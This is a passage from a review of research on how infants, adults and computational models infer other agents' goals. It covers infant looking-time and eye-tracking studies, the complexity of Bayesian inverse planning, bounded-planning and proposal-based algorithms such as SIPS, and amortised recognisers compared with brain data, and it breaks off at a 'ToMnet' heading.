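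Brain measurements are consistent with infants representing goals, but don't prove that they do. Southgate, Begus and colleagues (2014), in *Goal representation in the infant brain*, showed 18 nine-month-olds a cone that went around a barrier to collect one of two shapes. A region in the left parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, responded more when the cone went for a new shape than when it went for the same one again. A similar region responds this way in adults. The researchers varied the path separately, so the response can't have been to a new movement, but it could have been to a new pairing of cone and shape.

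A better associative explanation of the wall experiment is that nine months of watching people walk around furniture could teach a baby that things move directly unless something is in the way. But a baby who had learned this would expect efficient movement, just as in the rich interpretation, so the two accounts would differ mostly on where the expectation comes from.

### Learning from one's own reaching

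According to one long-standing theory, infants come to understand other people's actions by acting themselves. They start to reach for objects at around three to five months, which is about when they start to pass tests like Woodward's. The best-known evidence comes from "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro so that babies who can't yet grasp can pick up toys by batting at them. After a few minutes with the mittens, three-month-olds expected an adult in a matching mitten to keep reaching for the same toy. Untrained infants didn't expect this, and Robson and Kuhlmeier report that just watching someone else use the mittens didn't help. Practice matters at later ages too. In *Infant action understanding*, infants who had practised using a cane as a tool later imitated the goal of an experimenter who used one.

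However, infants also attribute goals to agents whose movements they could never have made themselves. Robson and Kuhlmeier give as examples non-human agents, unfamiliar tools and movements that no human body can perform. Some three-month-olds also expect efficient reaches without any training. Liu describes five experiments with 152 infants of that age, none of whom wore mittens. In one, a person reached over a barrier and a toy lit up as soon as the hand touched it. Once the barrier was gone, infants looked longer at the same curved reach than at a new, direct one. If the hand stopped short of the toy and the toy lit up half a second later, they looked equally long at both reaches. A preregistered replication produced the same pattern.

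In Liu's interpretation, three-month-olds already see people as agents with goals but are puzzled by grasping, because they don't understand how a hand can make an object move with it. The mittens would then teach them something about hands, which would explain why the benefit is so narrow. Infants trained with mittens understood reaches by a mittened hand but not a bare one, and the training didn't help when the test used different toys. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, likewise point out that the training gives infants extra information about causes, so its effect may not come from the motor experience itself. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also challenges the idea that infants must reach for things themselves before they can understand what a reach is for.

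Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, pooled data from infants who couldn't yet reach, because two earlier findings seemed to conflict. These infants expect efficient, goal-directed reaches after training, but under some conditions they do so without it. Both findings can be true if training helps but isn't necessary. Infants might also learn this expectation by watching adults, since even a three-month-old sees people reach for bottles and blankets every day. None of these experiments rules that out, so they don't show that the expectation is innate.

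### Predictive gaze

Looking time measures how infants react to an event that has already happened. Researchers can also use eye tracking to record where infants look before an action is complete, which tests more directly whether they predict it, and the two methods often give different results.

Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, measured both looking time and anticipatory looks in the same 24 nine-month-olds. An animated fish swam behind a disc, came out after about a second and went to one of two toys. After eight showings, the toys swapped places. Judged by looking time, 19 of the 24 infants expected the fish to keep going to the same toy, which matches Woodward's result. But the first time the fish went behind the disc after the swap, only six looked ahead to that toy's new location.

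A second experiment measured only predictive gaze, at five ages. The table gives the average percentage of test trials on which participants looked ahead to the old toy in its new place, or to the old place. On most of the remaining trials, they didn't look ahead soon enough.

| Age | To the old toy | To the old place |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 48% |
| 12 months | 27% | 42% |
| 24 months | 42% | 40% |
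| 36 months | 58% | 27% |
| Adults | 59% | 15% |

In an earlier eye-tracking study, Cannon and Woodward (2012) found that 11-month-olds do look ahead to the old toy when the agent is a human hand. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to reproduce this in two laboratories. One ran five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, changing the fish study step by step until it closely resembled Cannon and Woodward's. The other tested 104 people, including 11-month-olds. Infants did not predict the action from its goal in any of the experiments. They expected the agent to take the same path as before, whether it was a hand or an animated figure.

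Infants may know the goal but be unable to move their eyes in time. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, nine-month-olds showed no systematic anticipatory looking in a memory task, probably because it is still immature at that age. But this can't fully explain the fish results, because the nine-month-olds in Daum and colleagues' study looked ahead on almost three-quarters of the trials before the swap, more often than not to the correct side. After the swap, they did not reliably follow the toy.

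Another possibility is that infants work out whether an action fits a goal only after it ends, when they have all the information and up to a minute to look. That would still be goal inference from few observations, but it wouldn't be fast. Toddlers seem to be faster. In the pilot studies for *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a multi-laboratory project, children between 18 and 27 months looked ahead to an agent's goal. But the 521 toddlers in the main study did not look differently depending on whether the agent knew the relevant facts.

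### How well the findings replicate

Most of these experiments tested between 16 and 32 infants per group, so few that chance could produce a false result. Kunin and colleagues therefore combined 76 studies of what infants expect of agents and physical objects, covering 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked about two seconds, or 25%, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 62 of the 76 studies found a difference in that direction. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which is small but clearly above zero.

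One test suggested that researchers had published successes more readily than failures, but another found no sign of this. Correcting for the possible bias lowered the estimate to between 0.17 and 0.23. The sample included neither Woodward's original study nor the first barrier study, so the result doesn't depend on them.

Kunin and colleagues also found that infants who lost interest in the repeated event more quickly looked longer at visually new things, but not at unexpected ones. If surprise were only a response to a new image, these infants should have looked longer at both. Visual novelty is therefore unlikely to explain the results across the whole literature, although this finding can't show what infants were expecting in any particular study.

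Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated the jumping experiment over video calls with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months, who watched on their parents' laptops and tablets. The infants looked at the needlessly high jump for 19.7 seconds on average and at the efficient one for 14.1, compared with 16.3 and 11.4 seconds in the original laboratory study. Liu took part in both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication, but two newer papers report similar results in older infants. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent chose the less efficient of two ways to reach the same goal. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports that 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at an unnecessary detour, with strong statistical support. The same paper found no evidence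 that infants understand helping as making someone else better off, so their early reasoning may not extend far beyond one agent's own effort.

A new study run in many laboratories is a harder test than a meta-analysis, which can only pool the studies that researchers chose to run. One famous finding about infants did not replicate in such a study. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and could use the data from 567. Of those, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. The experiment measured which character infants liked, not what they expect an agent to do. Still, it is a reason to trust the evidence that infants expect efficient action, which comes from many studies, more than any result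 that rests on a few dozen infants.

### How few observations infants need

Infants in these experiments formed expectations after very little evidence. Hernik and Southgate's infants saw four approaches, and those in the study of effort and value saw six short scenes. According to *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Duh and Wang found that 14-month-olds could attribute a goal even to a person who later switched objects, if her first three actions were all on the same object. Infants can learn from so little because they start with strong assumptions about how agents move. Without them, an infant would have no reason to treat a detour around a wall differently from the same curve through empty space, however often she saw it.

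The experiments also included very few possible goals. The infant usually saw one or two objects on an otherwise empty stage, so the possible goals were already in view. Someone who watches a friend walk into a kitchen has to think of the possible goals first, and these experiments don't show how people do that.

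## Where the computation goes, and how a few good guesses reduce it

An infant who watches a block approach one of two objects has only two goals to compare. Someone who watches a friend in a kitchen has many more, and exact inference requires planning separately for each one. Researchers have reduced this computation mainly by planning only a few steps ahead for each goal and considering few goals.

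### What exact inference costs

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, exact inverse planning requires O(GBT) computation, which means that the computation grows at most in proportion to G × B × T. G is the number of possible goals, B is the planning budget, and T is the number of actions the observer has seen. The planning budget is the maximum number of search steps the observer takes for one goal after one action. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 10 actions, the observer needs up to 800 × 100 × 10 = 800,000 search steps.

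Computation proportional to G can still grow very quickly, because G itself can. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. He rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar, and she concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. If his hunger can be big, medium or little, and he either wants something sweet or doesn't, she has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations to compare. In general, k simultaneous goals with m possible values each give mᵏ combinations. Twenty goals that a person either has or lacks give more than a million combinations.

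Blokpoel proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a problem of goal inference. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "A or not B or C". Blokpoel replaced each variable with a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause with an observed action that the person performs exactly when the clause is true. Any set of goals that explains all the actions then also solves the logic problem. A fast method for inferring any combination of goals would therefore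 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The maze models of Baker and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their agents pursue one goal at a time, though that goal can change or include a stop on the way. Blokpoel showed that inference in these models is tractable, meaning a computer can do it in polynomial time. He also argued that the models are too specialised to describe goal inference in general, since people often do one thing for several reasons.

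### When the problem becomes easy

A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that people actually meet. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for conditions under which an observer can infer several goals in reasonable time. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, they found two such conditions, and either one is enough:

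- The person pursues few goals at once, and each goal has few possible values.
- The behaviour is unambiguous, and each goal has few possible values.

Ambiguity here is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best explanation. In Blokpoel's example, the mother assigns a probability of 0.6 to her son being a little hungry and wanting something sweet, so the ambiguity is 0.4.

The problem stays hard even with few observed actions, few available actions and few simultaneous goals if each goal can have many values. For example, three simultaneous goals with 800 possible values each give 512 million combinations. Blokpoel's thesis had concluded that either few simultaneous goals or low ambiguity would be enough to make the problem tractable, but the later results also require a limit on the number of values in both cases.

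Everyday scenes probably partly meet these conditions. People seldom pursue more than a handful of goals at once, and a few actions often remove most of the ambiguity. A woman who has filled the kettle, put a teabag in a mug and taken out the milk is almost certainly making tea. But when she first stood up, her behaviour was highly ambiguous, and she might have wanted quite a few different things.

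Zeppi and Blokpoel examined whether culture could supply the missing limit. They started from what the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls "mindshaping", the idea that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and so easier to understand. They found ways these processes might limit how many goals people pursue at once, which actions they choose from and how ambiguous those actions are, but none that would limit the number of values a goal can have. Even if everyone in a community had the same goals, that set of goals could still be enormous.

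An observer could instead consider only the few goals relevant to the scene. That helps only if the observer can find them without going through all the others, which Zeppi and Blokpoel call a notoriously hard problem. Blokpoel also points out that even finding an approximately best explanation is intractable for Bayesian networks in general. So a fast approximate method will probably work well in some kinds of situation and badly in others. He predicted that people would become slow or inaccurate when the person they are watching pursues many goals at once and acts ambiguously.

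### Planning a few steps ahead

Many early models computed the best action in every possible situation before using any observations of the agent's actions. That is manageable in a small maze, but a block-stacking puzzle can have about 100,000 arrangements, most of which will never occur. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this work by modeling the person as someone who doesn't plan everything in advance.

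In their model, the agent searches for a plan until its budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again from where it ends up. It also plans again if something unexpected happens. The budget is the number of situations the agent can examine in one search. It varies at random and averages 38 with the settings in most of their tests.

The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each situation s it could examine next, A* adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The ordinary algorithm always continues from the situation with the lowest total, f. The noisy version chooses one with probability

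P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where g is the goal and γ (gamma) sets how random the search is. The agent therefore usually looks in promising directions but sometimes misses a better one.

The observer infers goals with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a particle filter that keeps a small weighted set of hypotheses and updates it with each observation. Each hypothesis, or particle, pairs a goal with a partial plan. When the agent acts, the observer raises the weight of particles whose plans predicted the action and lowers the weight of the rest. The observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, so most observations require little or no new planning.

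Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a method that tried to compute the best action for the whole environment. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and the average time per action. In the gem puzzles, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems and uses up a key for each door it opens. The security problems involve attacks on computer servers and have about 10³⁰ possible situations.

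| Setting | Goals | SIPS correct | Full planning correct | SIPS time | Full planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Gem puzzles | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Block stacking | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Computer security | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

The taxi problem has only 125 possible situations, and planning for all of them was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the gem and security problems, full planning did no better than chance because it hadn't converged even after 250,000 updates. Part of SIPS's advantage therefore comes from being compared with an unfinished computation.

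In a second comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the full-planning method the observed paths in advance, so it could concentrate on situations that would occur. At the three-quarter point, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four settings, and it was slower than SIPS only in the gem puzzles. A real observer can't see the path in advance, but the result suggests that most of the saving comes from planning only where the agent goes.

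Many of the test paths also came from the same agent model that SIPS assumes, which made them easier to interpret. When five people produced the paths instead, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzles and 73% in block stacking.

### Seeing the goal behind a mistake

Assuming limited planning also changes how an observer interprets failure. Suppose an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door instead of first collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. An observer who assumes full planning and Boltzmann-rational choices expects an agent that wants the red gem to avoid this move, because it puts the gem permanently out of reach. The observer therefore becomes less confident that the agent wants the red gem, when a person would become sure of it. To an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, though, opening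 the first door looks like progress.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this example and extended the model to three kinds of mistake. The agent may not plan far enough ahead, may carry out a plan clumsily, or may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. For example, someone who turns back for her keys one step out of the house has probably just made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop more likely failed to plan.

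In the first experiment, 18 people watched agents in 16 gem puzzles and judged which gem each agent wanted. In the puzzle with two doors, participants recognised the agent's goal as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would never reach the gem. The model's answers correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 across all the puzzles.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched agents spell one of five words with lettered blocks, and the correlation was 0.86. In one example, an agent stacked "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People gave "pear" a high probability as soon as all its letters were in the tower. A Boltzmann-rational model instead favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

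Simpler models sometimes did just as well. A model that allowed for no mistakes except clumsy actions fit slightly better in gem puzzles where the agent had taken only a few false steps. The Boltzmann model also did surprisingly well on planning mistakes in the word task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions. Ordinary noise can explain a brief detour about as well as short-sighted planning can, so the richer model is most useful when a mistake is long or irreversible.

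Participants didn't always notice the mistakes. When asked afterwards about the last two examples they had seen, they reported a mistake in 81% of the flawed gem puzzles and 70% of the flawed word puzzles. In the word puzzles, they correctly identified clumsy actions only 20% of the time. An observer can apparently infer someone's goal without being able to explain where that person went wrong.

These results do not show that people make these inferences with little computation. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 particles for each goal and averaged ten runs, so the close fit in the word task required 5,000 particles for only five possible words. They left open how well an approximation that used less computation would predict individual people's inferences.

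### Working backwards from a single picture

An observer who sees a picture instead of a series of actions has more to infer, because the picture doesn't show where the agent came from. Chandra and colleagues used only 10 imagined routes per goal by borrowing a method from computer graphics. Graphics programs usually trace rays of light backwards from the camera, because most rays followed forwards from the lamps would never reach it.

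Chandra and colleagues likewise started from the agent's position in the picture. They traced one path forwards to the possible goal and another backwards into the past, so every imagined route passed through that position. At each backward step they favoured moves that a rational agent would have made, and corrected the weights to compensate. They stopped each backward path at random, with another correction, to avoid spending time on ever longer and less likely histories. They also reused distance-to-goal calculations from one step to the next.

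A picture could show any moment of a journey, so the method divides each route's probability by the route's length. A long detour through the agent's position therefore counts for less than a short route through the same place.

The gain was largest in the more complicated problems. Chandra and colleagues measured the error of an inference on a scale from 0, for perfect agreement with a reference answer, to 1, for none. In block-stacking pictures, the new method had an error of 0.36 with 10 imagined histories, while the older method's was 0.99. In gem puzzles where the agent held no key, the errors were 0.11 for the new method and 0.41 for the older one. The reference was the new method's answer with 1,000 histories, which may make that method look more accurate than it is. When the reference was the older method's answer with 10,000 histories, the errors for those gem puzzles were 0.41 for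 the new method and 0.67 for the older one.

Chandra and colleagues also asked 200 people about each type of picture and found that the model predicted their judgements well. But the method still has to consider every possible goal, so 800 goals would require 8,000 imagined histories.

### A few goals at a time

Most people who see a woman fill a kettle think of tea without first listing everything one can do in a kitchen, because hot water and tea often go together. The open-ended version of SIPS, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2024, uses such associations to suggest goals. This fast process, called a proposal, produces a few candidates, which the observer then checks by inverse planning.

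Their test case was Block Words, the word-guessing game with lettered blocks. After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It proposes N new words that fit the current arrangement of blocks. If the last action put **i** on top of **n** and **k**, for example, it may propose "pink".
2. For each new word, it simulates how someone spelling that word would have planned from the first action up to now.
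3. It gives each new word a weight according to how well those plans explain everything the person has done.
4. It extends the plans for the words it kept from the previous step and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. It resamples, which means drawing N words at random in proportion to their weights, so words with low weights tend to drop out.
6. It merges duplicates and adds their weights together.

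If the person now puts **t** on top of **p**, letter patterns alone still suggest "pink", because the blocks **i**, **n** and **k** haven't moved. But someone spelling "pink" needs to pick up **p**, and **t** is now in the way. If this adds two moves to the shortest way to finish the word, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 makes the action about seven times less probable than the most efficient one (e² ≈ 7.4). "Pink" loses weight and will probably disappear at the next resampling.

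The weight of a new word g at step t is

weight = P(g, plans, states, actions) / Q(g | sₜ, aₜ)

The numerator combines the word's prior probability with how well the word explains the whole history. Q is the probability that the proposal suggests the word, given the current arrangement and the last action. Suppose two words are equally common and explain the actions equally well, but the proposal suggests one four times as often. Each appearance of that word gets a quarter of the weight, so over many runs their total weights are about equal. In a single run with two samples, however, the correction can affect only the words that were sampled.

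Suppose an observer sees 10 actions, proposes two words after each, and has a planning budget of 100 search steps per round. A word proposed after the first action needs one round of planning, while a word proposed after the tenth needs ten, because the observer has to check it against the whole history. The proposed words therefore take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) × 100 = 11,000 search steps. Updating up to two older words after each of the last nine actions adds at most 2 × 9 × 100 = 1,800. The total is at most 12,800 steps, or 1.6% of the 800,000 that exact inference would need for 800 words.

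This advantage shrinks as the sequence gets longer, because the program must check each new word against more past actions. With 100 actions, the same calculation gives about 1.03 million search steps for the open-ended method and 8 million for exact inference, so the advantage falls from a factor of 62 to a factor of 8. In practice, the program reuses earlier results when a word comes up again, which keeps the growth in computation close to linear. A variant that discards old observations can guarantee linear growth, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that people also forget some of what they observe.

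### How people play Block Words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model on 100 adults in the United States, who each watched 8 of 16 scenarios. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 English words of three to eight letters, and the word could be any of them. Participants could add and remove guesses whenever the video paused. A correct guess earned less money the more guesses they had listed, which discouraged them from listing every word they could think of.

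The researchers compared the model with exact inference over all possible words and with proposals not checked by planning. They mainly measured the overlap between two sets of guesses. For each word, they took the smaller of the two probabilities, then added these up and divided by the sum of the larger ones. The score ranges from 0, when the guesses have no words in common, to 1, when they are identical.

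| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Open-ended model and people | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Exact inference and people | 0.31 |
| Unchecked proposals and people | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| One half of the participants and the other half | 0.44 |

A model with two hypotheses fit best, with an overlap of 0.35, and closed about a third of the gap between exact inference and the agreement among people. This is weak evidence for the number two, since versions with 5 to 50 hypotheses scored at most 0.02 lower. The variation among people's answers is better evidence that they use few hypotheses. The two-hypothesis model reproduced this variation best, while exact inference gives the same answer every time. However, differences in vocabulary could also cause some of the variation.

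The individual scenarios are more informative than the averages. In some, the letters suggested a word that made no sense given the person's earlier moves. For example, after someone put **m** on top of **f**, people favoured "take" over "make" and "fake", as did both planning models but not the unchecked proposals. People were considerably more accurate than unchecked proposals in such scenarios, which suggests that people checked their guesses against the actions.

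Other scenarios were garden paths, where the first few moves suggested a plausible but wrong word. In one of these, people held on to "atom" and "custom" even as the evidence changed. The model with two hypotheses did the same, because it kept its early guesses and could try only a few replacements. With more hypotheses, it tended to recover. People were generally even slower to change their minds, perhaps because they don't look for new guesses after every action.

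Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 scenario responses because participants had never updated their guesses or had only added new ones. They treated this as failure to follow the instructions, and for some participants it probably was. But participants who never drop a guess may also not be checking old guesses against new actions. Excluding their responses could make people look more like a model that filters its hypotheses.

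Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured speed on a laptop. In the next table, accuracy is the average probability that a method gave to the correct word. The figures for the planning methods come from the faster of two search settings.

| Method | Time per action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked proposals, 2 per action | 0.0004 s | 0.145 |
| Open-ended, 2 hypotheses | 0.08 s | 0.177 |
| Open-ended, 20 hypotheses | 0.44 s | 0.173 |
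| Exact inference | 7.31 s | 0.153 |

An approximation can be more accurate than exact inference because "exact" means only that the calculation follows exactly from the model's assumptions about how common words are and how people plan. If those assumptions are slightly wrong, an approximation with a different bias can do better on a particular set of puzzles. The difference in accuracy means little here, because there were only 16 scenarios and the researchers designed them all to have certain features. The difference in speed, a factor of about 90, matters much more.

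The average accuracy also doesn't show how unreliable a single run can be. With two hypotheses, the probability of the correct word had a standard deviation of 0.218 between runs, which is larger than the average itself. Using twenty hypotheses reduced this to 0.069 and still took less than half a second per action. The designer of an assistant could therefore use some extra computation to make its inferences more consistent, even though people may not do the same.

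Whether proposals are worth checking depends on how much computation planning takes. To assess which method was resource-rational, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each hypothesis from the reward for a correct guess. Exact inference always scored worse than the open-ended method. Unchecked guessing scored best when the penalty for planning was high enough, but planning was worthwhile over a wide range of penalties.

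### What a small set of guesses misses

If the proposal step never generates a goal, that goal can't be inferred, however well it would explain the actions. In one scenario the correct word was "chump", but the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last action, and the open-ended model with two hypotheses didn't propose it until then either. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability two actions earlier, because "chump" had been on its list from the start. The word's rarity alone therefore didn't rule it out. People and the open-ended model were slower because they seldom generated it as a hypothesis.

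More attempts help only if the right goal has a reasonable chance of coming up. If the proposal produces it with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. With two attempts after each of 10 actions, a goal with q = 0.1 is missed 12% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 is missed 82% of the time. Fifty attempts per action would reduce that 82% to less than 1%. If q is zero because the observer has never heard of the goal, no number of attempts is enough.

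The weights also don't show when the right goal is missing. If "jump" and "hump" are the only candidates left, they share all the probability, as tea and a snack did in the kitchen example. An assistant may therefore report 95% confidence in a goal only because it didn't consider a better one.

The quality of proposals matters more than their number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a cruder method that completed a randomly chosen tower instead of starting from the blocks involved in the last action. With two hypotheses, its overlap with human guesses was about 0.06 lower than the better method's, and even 50 hypotheses didn't make up the difference. The better method depended on patterns of which letters tend to go together, learned from word frequencies. Learning such patterns requires no labelled examples of people's goals, but it requires a lot of experience with the domain. For other domains,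 the researchers suggest extracting similar knowledge from language models.

Words are also unusually simple goals, because a dictionary lists them all and each one describes a single finished tower. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied the more varied goals that people invent when they play. They collected single-player games that people had made up and wrote each one as a short program that calculates a score from a record of the player's actions. A program can combine several conditions and specify their order, for instance by awarding a point for each ball that lands in a bin after the player has built a tower. There is no complete list of such programs, so an observer has to construct candidate goals from smaller parts.

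Davidson and colleagues built a system that constructs new games. It learned from games people had invented to score how suitable a program was as a game, then searched for varied programs with high scores. Human judges couldn't tell the new games from the human ones when both were of similar types. This suggests that a computer can propose rich and plausible goals, at least for games in one kind of environment. Inferring such a goal is harder, because an observer has to work out from a few throws of a ball which game a person is playing.

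## Learning to recognise goals without planning

An observer who considers only two goals after each action still has to plan for both, and start again with the next person who walks into the kitchen. Someone who has watched thousands of people in kitchens may be able to recognise a tea-maker at a glance, without planning. The machine equivalent is amortised inference, in which a system is trained in advance to map observations directly to conclusions. The computation used in training is then spread over every later use.

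### How to train a recogniser

A designer can build a recogniser in four steps:

1. Draw a goal g at random from the prior, so that common goals come up often.
2. Generate behaviour a that pursues this goal, using either a planning program or real people.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a neural network to output q(g | a), its probability for each goal given the behaviour.
4. Show the trained network some new behaviour and read off its answer in a single pass.

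Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, in small steps that increase this average:

(1/N) × [log q(g₁ | a₁) + log q(g₂ | a₂) + … + log q(g_N | a_N)]

Here N is the number of examples, and each g is the goal that produced the behaviour paired with it. An example scores 0 if the network gives the true goal a probability of 1, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches 0.

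With enough examples, a flexible enough network gets the highest average score by outputting the same posterior as Bayes' rule. In the earlier kitchen example, 100 simulated trips would include about 60 for tea and 40 for a snack. The friend would open the fridge first on 12 of the tea trips and 28 of the snack trips, so 70% of the fridge-first examples are labelled "snack". The next table shows the average score for three possible outputs on the 40 fridge-first examples, using natural logarithms.

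| Probability given to a snack | Average log probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 |

The best of these outputs is 0.7, the same value Bayes' rule gave, although the network never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. An overconfident output of 0.9 scores worse than 0.5, which favours neither goal.

Step 2 still requires planning. Suppose a designer generates a million examples of 10 actions each, with 100 search steps per action. That takes a billion search steps before the network can be used. Exact inference over 800 goals took up to 800,000 steps for each sequence of 10 actions, so the recogniser starts to save planning after about 1,250 sequences, not counting the computation needed to train and run the network. It is therefore worth building for an assistant with a million users, but not for a puzzle that someone will solve once.

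A recogniser can be trained on behaviour generated by a planning program or recorded from real people. The program's behaviour comes with goal labels, because the program starts from a known goal, but the recogniser also learns any errors in the program's model of how humans act. Recorded human behaviour avoids those errors, but someone has to find out what each person was trying to do.

### Do people reuse their inferences?

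Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, developed algorithms that do extra computation at the start to answer many later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, proposed that people do something similar. Most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. People seem to reuse earlier work. For example, most viewers struggle to make sense of a well-known blotchy photograph of a dalmatian, but once they have seen the dog, they recognise it immediately every time.

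Gershman and Goodman tested the idea with a story about military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior defected and 0.3 if his superior stayed loyal. Participants answered questions about who had defected, and the answer to one simpler question was a useful step towards answering a harder one. In the first experiment, 146 people saw the questions in one of two orders. When the simpler question came first, each person's answer to it helped predict their answer to the harder one (correlation 0.28). When it came afterwards, the correlation was −0.11, not reliably different from zero. In the second experiment, people also answered the harder question relatively faster if they had already answered the simpler one.

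This is evidence that people store and reuse parts of an inference. The effect was modest, though, and the speed analysis included only the 103 of 134 participants who chose the more likely answer. The experiments also involved probabilities that participants had just read about, so they don't show that people develop a general ability to recognise goals from years of watching others.

### Recognising friends and enemies

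Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, tested recognition more directly. They used 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel, in which two shapes move around walls and push or carry two objects. In total, 308 people judged whether the shapes' relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial. Their judgements often differed from the instructions given to the program that made the animations. Of 296 videos in which the program gave the shapes neutral goals, 80 were most often judged friendly and 120 adversarial. Malik and Isik therefore scored their models against people's judgements, not the program's labels.

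The SocialGNN network turns each frame into a graph. Each point in the graph represents a shape or object, with features such as position, speed and size, and a link joins any two that are touching. The network combines the graphs over time and outputs one of the three relationships. It does not represent either shape's goals.

SIMPLE, the inverse-planning model used for comparison, starts from hypotheses about the shapes' goals and relationship. It simulates how the shapes would move under each hypothesis, compares the simulations with the video, and revises the hypotheses over several rounds.

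SocialGNN matched people's judgements better than SIMPLE on new videos from the set that supplied its training examples. It had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on human judgements and SIMPLE wasn't, though each round of training used only 300 videos, which is very few for a neural network. On 100 videos with new layouts and goals, SIMPLE did better but used thousands of times as much computing power.

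The links between touching shapes and objects helped SocialGNN perform better. A similar network without the graph did worse, even when Malik and Isik gave it a list of which things were touching. SocialGNN also did worse when they removed the links between shapes and objects but kept those between the two shapes. What someone does to the ball evidently matters for telling whether they are helping or hindering.

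Malik and Isik also checked whether SocialGNN had simply learned to imitate inverse planning. They measured how well each model predicted which videos people would judge alike, after removing what its predictions shared with the other model's. On the familiar type of video, the remaining correlation was 0.43 for SocialGNN and 0.14 for SIMPLE. On the new layouts, it was 0.34 for SocialGNN and 0.33 for SIMPLE. Each model therefore captured something about people's judgements that the other missed.

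That makes it plausible that people use both recognition and simulation, but the task was easy for a recogniser. "Friendly" is one of three broad categories, and a person can see that two shapes are cooperating without knowing what they are trying to achieve.

### Both models match activity in the same brain regions

If people both recognise and simulate, different brain regions might do each. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They analysed data from 25 adults who had watched 50 of the animations, each cut to 10 seconds. Before analysing the data, they registered their predictions that SocialGNN would best match a perceptual region, the right posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), and that SIMPLE would best match a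 mentalising region, the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ).

In both regions, each model explained some of the variation in activity that the other didn't, so the results didn't show this division of labour. The regions are close together and overlap slightly in some people, but removing the shared parts didn't change this. A visual network without the graph structure matched neither region.

Malik and colleagues then divided each video into five two-second windows. The match with SocialGNN rose early and then fell, while the match with SIMPLE grew steadily towards the end. People may therefore start with a quick visual impression and work out the goals as they see more. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the difference in timing was clear in the pSTS but only a trend in the TPJ (p = 0.062).

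Functional MRI is also too slow to show whether each region does both kinds of computation or the two regions quickly exchange results. Because participants were told to pay attention to the relationship between the shapes, the study can't show what the brain does without that instruction.

### ToMnet

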